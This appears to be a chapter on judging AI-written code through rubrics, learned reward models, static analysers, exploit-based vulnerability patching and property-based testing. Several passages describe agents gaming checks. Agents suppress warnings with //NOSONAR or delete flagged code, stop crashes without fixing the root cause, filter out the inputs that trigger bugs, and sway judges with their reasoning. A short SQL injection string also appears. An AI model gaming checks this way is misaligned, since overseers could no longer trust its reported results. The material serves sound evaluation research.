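Maintainers can't read sixteen attempts at every task, let alone the millions that a training run produces. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tried to get some of the same scrutiny from models. In the main experiments, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository as it was before the fix and writes a rubric for the task, usually with more than 20 criteria. The criteria fall under four headings: whether the patch edits the right places and no others, does what the description asks, avoids cheating and collateral damage (such as weakening existing tests), and would behave properly when run. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential).

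A judge, GPT-5, then reads the task description, the rubric and the patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. It runs nothing. If criterion *i* has weight *w* and a mark *s* of 1 or 0, the patch's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A rubric for the booking function might require that the merged booking ends at the later of the two end times (weight 3), that unrelated functions stay unchanged (2), that existing tests remain in force (2) and that the patch adds no new dependency (1). The faulty patch fails only the first criterion, so it scores 5/8, or 0.63. But in a rubric of 20 criteria with an average weight of 2, the same failure would lose 3 points out of 40, and the patch would score 0.93. Partial credit helps rank flawed attempts, but it means that a fatal bug may barely lower the score.

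Raghavendra and colleagues tested how well the method picks correct attempts. Two small open models each attempted every one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. The researchers then used various methods to pick one attempt per task, and counted a pick as correct if it passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
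| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a fix that an agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By a judge with only the description and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By an agent-written rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics closed about 60% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one, and agent-written tests closed less than 40%. Generated tests have to run in the project's environment, and they help only if some of the 16 patches pass and others fail. They also cost about twice as much (50 cents per task, against 25 for a rubric). Still, most of the gain comes from having a capable model read the patch. With Qwen3-32B, the judge gained 14.5 points over a random choice without a rubric, and adding the rubric gained another 3.5. When the model wrote its rubrics from the description alone, without exploring the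 repository, the results fell by 4.0 points for one set of patches and 1.4 for the other.

### How closely rubric scores follow the tests

Selection uses only the top-scoring patch. To compare all the scores with the hidden test results, Raghavendra and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.886. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests has a higher score than a randomly chosen patch that failed, with ties counting as half. Scores unrelated to the test results would give 0.5, and scores that always ranked passing patches higher would give 1. ROC-AUC is not an accuracy rate, which would require choosing a score above which to accept a patch.

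The figure seems to pool patches from all the tasks, which can inflate a score. Most patches for an easy task pass and score well, while most for a hard task fail and score badly, so a rubric can get many pairs right without being able to compare two attempts at the same task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) compared only patches for the same task in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They adapted the method, used newer models to write and apply the rubrics, and scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems. The average within a task was 0.826. The rubric ordered every pair correctly on 27% of the 400 tasks with both passing and failing patches, and did no better than chance on 9%.

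Rubric scores are noisy, as reviewers' judgments are. When the judge scored a patch repeatedly with the same rubric, the standard deviation was only 0.02. But when the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average, so it is hard to compare two patches scored with different rubrics.

Gerek and colleagues also scored the human patches, which averaged 0.814, with about 9% scoring below 0.5. The AI patches that passed the tests averaged 0.836, so by this measure they are about as good as the human ones. The maintainers in METR's study, however, accepted 68% of the human patches and only about 40% of the passing AI patches. The two studies cover different systems and tasks, and passing patches come disproportionately from easy tasks, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, such a score probably doesn't capture most of what maintainers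 object to.

The results for individual systems call for similar caution. Passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 systems, but only 0.06 higher for the strongest. A strong agent's failing patches may be near misses, or correct patches that failed unfair tests, or their mistakes may be harder to see by reading. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

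### Patches that pass the tests and score badly

Patches that pass the tests but get a low rubric score can show whether rubrics add anything to tests. Raghavendra and colleagues examined such patches in a sample of 100 tasks, counting any score below 0.7 as a rejection. They had GPT-5 classify the reasons for rejection, with the human fix and the hidden tests for reference. It rated 54% of the reasons as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as not useful, for example because the criterion required one particular solution or repeated another criterion.

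One useful objection concerns a patch to the plotting library matplotlib. Saving a figure that had a small plot inside a larger one could crash the program. The patch stops the crash by giving the inner plot a size of zero, and it passes the hidden tests. But the saved figure's layout then ignores the inner plot, which is no longer in the right place. The rubric required the fix to preserve the inner plot's position and size. It also required setting a particular attribute in a particular method, which another correct fix might not do.

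The 54 to 46 split is weak evidence because no person checked it and GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics. If GPT-5 misread a patch the first time, it could easily misread it again.

Gerek and colleagues examined a few disagreements by hand and found errors in both the tests and the rubric scores. One Django task involved a crash when a year is out of range. Thirteen of the 15 systems caught the error in the existing handler, and nine of those patches got a perfect rubric score. All 15 systems failed the hidden test because it requires the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, a patch scored 0.943 on the rubric even though a badly indented line prevented Python from importing the file. A basic syntax check would have caught the error. In another Django task, four patches made the same one-line change to a setting, but three scored 0.76 and the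 fourth scored 0.24.

### Why the hidden tests can't settle it

These cases show that a rubric is sometimes right when the tests are wrong, but not how often. A benchmark that uses the hidden tests as its answer key can't measure the frequency.

Suppose half of all patches are good, and the tests reject 15% of the good ones and accept 10% of the bad ones. A judge that never makes a mistake will agree with the tests on 85% of the good patches and 90% of the bad ones, which is 87.5% overall. Rating judges by their agreement with the tests would therefore rank it below a judge that copies every mistake in the tests, which would agree with them 100% of the time.

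The same thing happens in the selection experiment. The last row of the table is the highest possible result because the same tests select and grade the patches. If a rubric picks the better of two patches and that patch fails the tests, the rubric loses a point. The rubric's 40.6% therefore measures how well it predicts the test results, and making the rubric worse could raise that number, for example by adding criteria that reward the names used in the tests.

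Predicting test results is still useful, because many projects have few tests or no working environment to run them in. For those projects, an easily computed score that usually agrees with decent tests is better than nothing. But checking the claim that rubrics detect problems that tests miss requires a reference standard other than the tests.

### SWE-RM and other scorers trained on test results

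The same limit applies more strongly to a model that has learned from the tests. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a scorer on about 100,000 agent runs, using test results as the labels. It reads the whole record of a run, including every command and its output, along with the final patch, and then answers yes or no to whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no":

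$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}},$$

where each ℓ is the log-probability of that answer. Choosing the best of 32 runs this way raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

A scorer that reads the whole run gets more evidence, such as whether the agent ever reproduced the bug, but also sees the agent's account of its success. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the record of the run from their judges because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway a judge's verdict.

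Shum and colleagues also found that a scorer can be good at selecting runs but still provide a poor training signal. Two of their early scorers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used the scorers as rewards, one model improved steadily, while training with the other scorer became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which run scores highest, but training uses the score of every run. The scorer that failed had a ROC-AUC 0.095 lower, and its calibration was about three times worse. (When a scorer is well calibrated, about 70% of the runs it scores at 0.7 pass.) The finished SWE-RM worked best together with tests. A model trained on both signals solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

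A scorer can be more accurate than its labels if the label errors are random, because random errors tend to average out over many examples. Shum and colleagues also dropped tasks that no run had solved, since many of those have unfair tests or vague descriptions. But neither averaging nor dropping tasks corrects for what tests systematically leave out, so a messy patch that passes is still labeled "yes".

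*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that is given the human fix and searches the repository for evidence before scoring a patch. Its ROC-AUC on SWE-bench Verified patches was 0.810, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.4 used as a judge without task-specific training. The training examples came from a teacher model that reasoned about each patch and gave a verdict, and the researchers kept only those where the verdict matched the tests. This filter removes a lot of bad reasoning, but it also removes any case in which the teacher was right and the tests were wrong.

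### Other reference standards

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had models review 90 Django patches that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They classed 55 of the patches as wrong, using tougher tests and a manual recheck of the labels. The models could run code and write their own tests. At its default effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, accepting only those that such a reviewer approves would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. However, in 32 of the 55 cases, the tougher test may check for something the issue doesn't require, so some of the 26 acceptances could be correct.

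Model judges can also be compared with human raters. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had experts edit a model-written rubric once for each bug, and a model judge then applied the rubrics to 115 patches. The judge's agreement with the human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.57 overall and 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the raters were unanimous. According to Gerek and colleagues, the raters worked from the same edited rubrics. The result is therefore stronger evidence about whether a model can apply a rubric than about whether the rubric lists the right things.

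*MathlibPR* tests language models and agents against the decisions of real maintainers of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean. When a contribution builds, Lean has already confirmed its proofs, which leaves the reviewer to judge whether it follows the library's conventions and belongs there. The models and agents, including Codex and Claude Code, struggled to distinguish contributions that were ready to merge from ones that built but needed revision or were never merged. This task is close to the one METR gave its maintainers, except that most of the question of correctness is already settled.

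Having maintainers write the criteria may be more reliable. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects and defined what "mergeable" means there. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric that covers correctness, style and the project's conventions. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task. A rubric can be reused for any number of attempts at the same task, but a new issue in a working project doesn't have one.

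## Static analysis of generated code

A static analyser doesn't run the code, so it needs no test inputs and often no working build. It can also check qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether a function is hard to follow.

### Types, patterns and data flow

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds and compares that with what the surrounding code needs. If the booking function stored an end time as text, the checker would flag the line that later compares it with a number.

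Pattern rules match constructions that are often dangerous. Bandit, an analyser for Python, turns a program into a tree of statements and expressions, then runs small checks on it. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. One Semgrep rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs any text it receives as code.

Data-flow analysis follows a value through the program. Suppose the rental company's website lets visitors look up a room:

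```
room = request.args["room"]                  # source: text from the visitor
query = "SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE room = '" + room + "'"
db.execute(query)                            # sink: the database runs it
```

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a room name gets every booking in the database. The analyser has lists of sources, where text from outside enters the program, and sinks, where such text can do damage. It marks `room` as untrusted, then marks `query` because it contains `room`, and raises an alert when `query` reaches `db.execute`. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, stores the code in a database and searches it for such paths, including those that run through several functions.

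Now suppose the last line runs only if some other function returns true. By Rice's theorem, no tool can always determine whether that function ever returns true. An analyser that treats the line as reachable can raise a false alarm, one that treats it as unreachable can miss a real vulnerability, and one that keeps analysing may have to stop without an answer.

Many errors arise simply because the analyser's lists of input sources and safety checks are incomplete. If the company wrote its own function to reject anything but real room names, the analyser may not recognise it and will raise a false alarm. If the text arrives in an uploaded calendar file and such files aren't on the list of sources, the analyser will give no warning. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found both kinds of error in mature tools with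 fixed lists.

### Counting the paths through a function

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. Here is the whole booking function:

```
def merge(bookings):
    bookings = sorted(bookings, key=start_time)
    merged = bookings[:1]
    for later in bookings[1:]:                     # decision 1
        earlier = merged[-1]
        if later.start < earlier.end:              # decision 2
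            earlier.end = max(earlier.end, later.end)
        else:
            merged.append(later)
    return merged
```

Drawn as a flow chart, the function has six boxes (the setup, the loop test, the `if` test, the joining step, the appending step and the return) and seven arrows between them. The complexity is

$$M = \text{arrows} - \text{boxes} + 2 = 7 - 6 + 2 = 3,$$

which is also the number of decisions plus one. The faulty version without `max` scores 3 as well. A programmer who wrote out the `max` as an `if` would get a correct function with a score of 4, which is worse than the faulty one.

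SonarQube, an analyser made by Sonar, also computes cognitive complexity, which adds a penalty for nesting. This function would score 4: one for the loop, two for the `if` inside it and one for the `else`. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, who work at Sonar, acknowledge in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* that neither number measures correctness, but claim that both indicate how long review and testing will take.

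### Findings in code that passed its tests

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) applies three static analysers to 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. It reports detailed results for the best model from each of ten organisations. Among programs that passed their tests, Pylint, a checker for style and likely mistakes, found an average of 5 to 16 issues per easy problem and 10 to 59 per hard one, depending on the model. For most models, most of these issues were style violations. Probable errors averaged about 0.5 per program or less. SonarQube found almost no security problems, but short puzzle solutions contain little that an attacker could exploit.

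Whether a model's pass rate predicts its findings depends on the denominator. Sonar's own researchers, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, ran SonarQube on five models' solutions to 4,442 Java tasks and found "no direct correlation" with the pass rate. Their counts actually show two perfect rank correlations, in opposite directions:

| Model | Tests passed | Findings per program | Findings per 1,000 lines |
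|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 0.88 | 32.4 |

The better models wrote more code and had fewer findings per line. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the counts include findings in programs that failed their tests. Sabra and colleagues' "issues per passing task" also includes those findings, because it divides the findings in all programs by the number of programs that passed.

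Huang and colleagues also found that on LiveCodeBench, models with higher pass rates tended to write longer programs with more style findings, while on HumanEval, higher pass rates more often went with fewer findings.

A newer model can pass more tests and still produce code with more security findings. In Sonar's later evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82.0% of the tests, up from 78.7% for GPT-5.5, but security findings rose from 68 to 197 per million lines. Across 4,444 programs, that is roughly 48 findings for GPT-5.5 and 148 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Findings in the most severe class fell by half.

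A working exploit proves that code has a security hole, which an alert alone does not. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 145 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. The researchers removed the vulnerable code and asked six models to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. When the models saw only the file that had contained the code, 56.9% of their attempts passed the functional tests, and an exploit worked on 78% of those. The exploit rate should be lower for ordinary code, because human developers had written vulnerable code in every one of these cases. Still, the result shows that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security.

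### How often the alerts are right

Yu and colleagues also ran CodeQL and a similar tool, Joern, on 28,984 programs that had passed their functional tests. The analysers missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke and flagged 27% of those that survived. Their alerts were right 87% of the time because about three quarters of the programs were exploitable. If only a tenth were exploitable, about 20% of alerts would be right at the same error rates.

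Some of the 27% may be real vulnerabilities that the exploit didn't trigger. When the researchers wrote variants of the exploits for a sample of tasks, the variants broke 7.3% of the programs that the original exploits had not broken.

Those searches targeted the specific weakness behind each task. Lunghi and colleagues got much weaker results from Semgrep and Bandit with general rule sets. On one benchmark, the two tools flagged only 4–6% of the working programs that failed a security test. On another, which tests web applications by attacking them as they run, exploits succeeded against 39% of the flagged applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 41% of all its working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable.

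Static analyzers also show large error rates when compared with human review. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had trained reviewers examine 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each for one weakness. The reviewers found 39% vulnerable. Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40%, but it missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and 48% of its alerts were wrong. CodeQL flagged fewer programs. It missed 66% of the vulnerable ones, and 33% of its alerts were wrong.

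Reviewers don't always agree either. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, two engineers with seven and eight years of experience labeled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure and agreed on 33, a kappa of 0.36. In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the same engineer was stricter.

There is less evidence on whether complexity and maintainability scores match reviewers' judgments. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Sabra and colleagues had people read the programs. One widely used score, the maintainability index computed by the tool Radon, rewards comments regardless of whether their content helps a maintainer. It combines length, complexity and a few other counts, and comments can contribute up to 29 of its 100 points. On hard problems, passing programs by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 40 lines of code each and similar complexity, but the index averaged 41 for DeepSeek and 67 for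 Gemini. The DeepSeek programs had almost no comments, while the Gemini programs had 17 lines of them. A general rule set also can't check whether code follows a project's own conventions, and failure to follow them was among the complaints of METR's maintainers.

### Removing the alert without fixing the code

Splitting a function, like adding comments, can improve such scores with little effort. Moving the `if` and `else` of the booking function into a helper function lowers the highest complexity of any function from 3 to 2, but the total rises from 3 to 4 and a reader has two functions to follow. Splitting a function sometimes makes code clearer, but the highest complexity falls whether or not it does.

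Warnings are even easier to remove. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), a paper on an agent that repairs SonarQube warnings, describes the two ways to suppress them in Java. The comment `//NOSONAR` silences every warning on its line, and an annotation can silence a rule for a whole class, including code added later. Suppression is legitimate when a warning is false, but a check that counts only the remaining warnings can't distinguish a suppressed false alarm from a suppressed bug. Deleting the offending code also removes the warning. The commercial checker in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study by the checker's developer, therefore also alerts the agent when a file that the change was supposed to add is missing.

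An agent can game an analyser unintentionally while trying to follow its advice. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, their program deleted the flagged line, added the alert to the prompt and let the model continue. On tasks that tend to trigger alerts, this raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no alerts from 10% to 57%. But the share that worked and that a separate model judge rated secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across three models and four ways of passing on the alerts, the improvement was significant in all 12 comparisons when measured by the analysers, but in only 2 when measured by the judge.

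In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and Treude (2025) fed findings from static analysers back to GPT-4o and cut security issues from over 40% to 13%. They measured the improvement with the same kind of tool, which is a reason for caution about this and similar results.

Acting on a false alarm can also break working code. The web applications in Lunghi and colleagues' study had to accept connections from outside their container, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. Fewer exploits then succeeded, partly because the server could no longer be reached from outside the container.

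Some researchers have used analyser findings in training rewards. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives partial credit for passing tests and subtracts a penalty for serious Bandit findings, and *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) also pairs an analyser with tests. The tests are essential because an empty program triggers no alerts. If the reward treated every alert as a failure, the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured would give a *J* of (1 − 0.27) − 0.40 = 0.33, so training could still work if the errors were random. But an analyser's misses are systematic. If it overlooks an off-by-one bounds check, it will overlook the same mistake every time, so the reward won't discourage the model from making it.

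### Repairs that only stop the crash

An exploit is good evidence that a program is vulnerable, but an agent asked to repair the program can stop the exploit from working without fixing the vulnerability. Pogorelec reported in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (October 2026) that AI patches often stop a crash without passing the tests that a project's maintainers wrote for the fix.

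*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) uses 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects: 62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it and tests that the maintainers added with their own fix. To pass, a patched program must build, survive ten runs on the triggering input, pass the project's existing tests, and then pass the maintainers' new tests.

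A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two end points, shows why the last step matters. PHP stores each value's type as a number, such as 5 for a decimal, 6 for text and 7 for an array. If at least one end point was text or an array, `range()` added the two type numbers and treated both end points as text if the sum was 12 or more. The numbers for a decimal and an array add up to 12, so `range(9.9, [])` made PHP read an array as text and crash.

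The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would raise an error where the crash occurs unless both end points are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. But the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. Only the maintainers' new test catches the difference.

Le and colleagues gave three Claude models the bug reports and instructions for building and testing each project, but not the triggering inputs:

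| | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the crash | 77.7% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Passed the existing tests | 97.3% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Passed the maintainers' new tests | 43.8% | 48.2% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 bugs, but 33 of those fixes still failed the new tests. The existing tests caught very little. Le and colleagues write that success on the new tests improved much more slowly than success at stopping crashes, but in their figures it improved faster, by 16.9 points compared with 12.5. The gap between the two narrowed slightly, from 33.9 points to 29.5.

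In the Go projects, showing Claude Sonnet 4.0 the check itself, a short program that triggers the bug, raised its success at stopping the crash from 69.4% to 95.2%. Its success on the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. For the C and C++ bugs, where the triggering input was usually an unreadable binary file, showing it made no difference to either rate.

The audits of SWE-bench found that maintainers' tests can be too narrow, so some of the 33 patches may be acceptable. Each condition also had only one run, and several newer models have since come out. But other studies support the same conclusion. *PatchBench* (2026) compared 11 agents on C and C++ bugs and found that grading with only the input that triggers the bug inflated their success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. The three best agents stopped over 97% of the crashes but solved only about half of the tasks under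 stricter tests.

Human reviewers find the same fault in such patches. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defense research agency DARPA, reports that manual reviewers found errors in 20 of 53 patches from one system and 26 of 57 from another, although all the patches had passed every automatic check. A common error was to stop an infinite loop by capping the number of repetitions without correcting the cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites a figure of about 16 minutes for reading a patch this closely, so it runs the automatic checks first and gives human raters only the patches that pass.

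## Property-based testing and comparison with a reference program

The author of an example test has to think of the input that goes wrong. Property-based testing leaves that search to a program.

### From a rule to a counterexample

The author supplies a property, which is a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a generator, which produces random valid inputs. A library such as Hypothesis, for Python, then runs the function on many generated inputs and checks the rule each time. For the booking function, a useful property is that the merged bookings cover exactly the same hours as the originals:

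```
@given(lists(bookings()))            # generator: random lists of bookings
def test_merge(original):
    before = hours(original)         # the set of hours booked
    merged = merge(original)
    assert hours(merged) == before   # property
```

The faulty function satisfies this property on 1–3 and 2–5, just as it passes an example test with that pair. But if the generator produces 1–5 and 2–3, the original bookings cover four hours and the merged booking covers two, so the test fails. The person writing the test didn't have to think of that pair or work out its correct answer.

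The first list that fails may contain a dozen bookings at odd times. Hypothesis then shrinks it by trying simpler lists, with fewer bookings or smaller numbers, and keeping any that still fail. Here it could get down to 0–2 and 0–1, where it's easy to see that the second booking has cut the first one short.

A property test is code and can have bugs of its own. This test has to compute the original hours before calling `merge`, because `merge` alters the booking objects it receives. If the test computed them afterwards, the faulty function would already have shortened 1–5 to 1–3, so the two sides of the comparison would agree and the test would pass for every possible pair of bookings.

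### How the generator sets the odds

If a share *p* of independently generated inputs triggers a bug, the probability that *n* inputs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.01, this is about 37% after 100 inputs, the number Hypothesis draws by default, and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The same bug can have a very different *p* under different generators. The earlier figure of one nested pair in three assumes that the generator picks all four end points at random. Suppose the author wants more realistic data and has each booking start at any hour of the year and last one to four hours. Two bookings then rarely overlap at all, and only about one pair in 10,000 exposes the bug, so 1,000 pairs would miss it about 90% of the time. If every booking lasts exactly one hour, *p* is zero and more inputs don't help. (A proof covers all inputs and so doesn't depend on a generator.)

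### Agents that write the properties

People use property-based tests less than example tests, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Language models can read documentation and propose properties. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do this. The benchmark has 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with 365 planted bugs that the libraries' own tests don't catch. The agent gets the faulty library and its documentation but no bug report. The agent gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the library as given and passes once that bug alone is fixed.

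When asked for property tests, the best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When asked only for a test that fails because of a bug, the agents wrote example tests. Asking for property tests instead had effects ranging from an 8-point drop in the share of bugs found (Grok 4.1 Fast) to a 42-point rise (Opus 4.8).

The 42-point gain is weak evidence for the value of properties themselves, because much of it may come from asking for thorough work. Under the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 tended to stop after exposing one bug. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, without explaining what kinds of property to look for, produced essentially the same gain.

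The two prompts also led to different mistakes. In a sample of failures under the open-ended prompt, 59% came from tests with a wrong expected value. Under the property prompt, 62% came from the generator. In half of those cases the agent had used a Hypothesis filter to exclude the inputs that trigger the bug, and in the other half its range of values was too narrow to include them, so *p* in the formula was zero in both.

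Jing and colleagues chose bugs that a property can expose and dropped problems that two reference models had solved completely, so the 83% doesn't estimate what share of ordinary bugs property tests would find.

### False alarms in real software

Nobody knows how many bugs real software contains, but people can check whether the reported ones are real. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent on 100 popular Python packages. It read the code and documentation, proposed properties, tested them, reconsidered any failures and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model scored highest, and judged that 56% were valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later rubric, 18 were valid.

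These judgments are uncertain, because the two reviewers had a kappa of only 0.31 before they discussed their disagreements, and neither maintained the packages. But some of the bugs were beyond dispute. One function was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks, and the agent tested whether the chunks could be put back together. The test failed because the function returned the first chunk over and over, and the maintainers merged a fix.

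In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave almost the same prompt to a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and tried it on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote-login program OpenSSH. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had also reported the remaining 44.

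The three rejections understate how often the tests raise false alarms, because the reports had already been filtered. In the bug hunt, a model discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. When two of the researchers examined 30 distinct failures straight from the tests, only 9 were real bugs. Without the filtering, perhaps two thirds of the failures would have wasted a maintainer's time, although a sample of 30 leaves a wide margin of error.

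A tool that only looks for crashes would also have missed most of the 180 reported bugs, because in 156 of them the program kept running normally and gave a wrong result. However, MetaMut, a specialised tool for finding compiler crashes, found 23 in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found 4 different ones.

### Rules the code never promised, and rules that catch nothing

A property can be wrong because the code was never meant to satisfy it. Maaz and colleagues' agent found that the `easter()` function in a date library sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also compute Easter in the Julian calendar. The agent also expected the `LookupDict` class to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name and inheritance, but the maintainer had already said that it wasn't supposed to. The agent's prompt told it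 to test only properties explicitly stated in the code, but this evidently didn't prevent such mistakes.

A property can also be true of the correct program and still catch very little. Naziri and colleagues give the example of checking only that a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses elements can pass that check. The booking function has several such properties. Merging twice should give the same result as merging once, and the faulty version satisfies that on every input. Shuffling the list of bookings shouldn't change the result, but checking this exposes the bug only when two bookings start at the same time. So *p* depends on the property as well as the generator.

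Even the rule about covering the same hours is incomplete, since a function that returns the bookings unchanged satisfies it. Adding the rule that no two merged bookings overlap would rule out that function, but not one that returns the same hours as separate one-hour bookings.

When a property is too strict, it produces a counterexample that a person can examine to decide whether the program or the property is wrong. A property that is too weak keeps passing, so finding it requires running it on programs known to be wrong and checking whether any of them fail, as Jing and colleagues did with their planted bugs. If a program known to be correct is also available, running the properties on it can automatically filter out those that are too strict.

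### Borrowing the answers from another program

A trusted program can also supply the expected answers. For bookings, someone could write a slow but simple version that marks every booked hour on a calendar and reads off the blocks. The test would generate random bookings, run both versions and compare the results.

Naziri and colleagues found that 41% of the agent's tests compared the output with another run or another implementation. One test compared the text-replacement function of ArangoDB, a database, with Python's built-in one. When the text was empty, Python returned an empty text, while ArangoDB returned no value and a warning. The developers merged a fix the next day. When no second program was available, the agent sometimes wrote one. To test a tool that lists when scheduled jobs will run, it wrote a 92-line reference program based on the manual and compared the times. Such a reference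 program can also be wrong, and if the same AI model wrote the program under test, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

A reference program also determines the expected output in cases that nobody has consciously decided. The calendar version combines 1–3 and 3–5 into a single block, while `merge` keeps them separate. The company never said which it wanted, so a failed comparison here shows only that the two programs differ.

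*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by defining success as matching the reference program's behavior. The agent receives a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. It has to write source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts video.

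To build the hidden tests, another agent with access to the source code ran the original program on many inputs and recorded what it did. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The tests are fixed examples rather than rules that a library checks on fresh random inputs, but nobody had to work out the expected results by hand.

This design avoids the main unfairness in SWE-bench, where tests could require a function name the agent could not have known. A test in *ProgramBench* checks only what a user could observe, and the agent can run the original program to see what it does. If the original has a bug, reproducing it counts as correct. Yang and colleagues audited all the tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. Vetto, a company that makes such tasks, nevertheless describes controls for unfair tests, information leaks and duplicate tests in *ProgramBench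 Vetted*, its rebuilt set of 50 tasks. Duplicate tests award credit for the same behavior more than once.

False accepts are harder to prevent. The generated tests run about 80% of a program's lines on average, more than the projects' own tests do (57%), but only 47% of FFmpeg's. A test can also run a line without checking its result, so Yang and colleagues tried the tests on a dummy program that is obviously wrong. It passed 18.5% of the tests in suites written without quality controls, and 3.7% after an automatic tool had flagged weak tests for the agent to rewrite. They deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. But a test that rejects the dummy can still miss smaller errors, so a rebuilt program could pass every test and differ from the original on an unusual combination of options.

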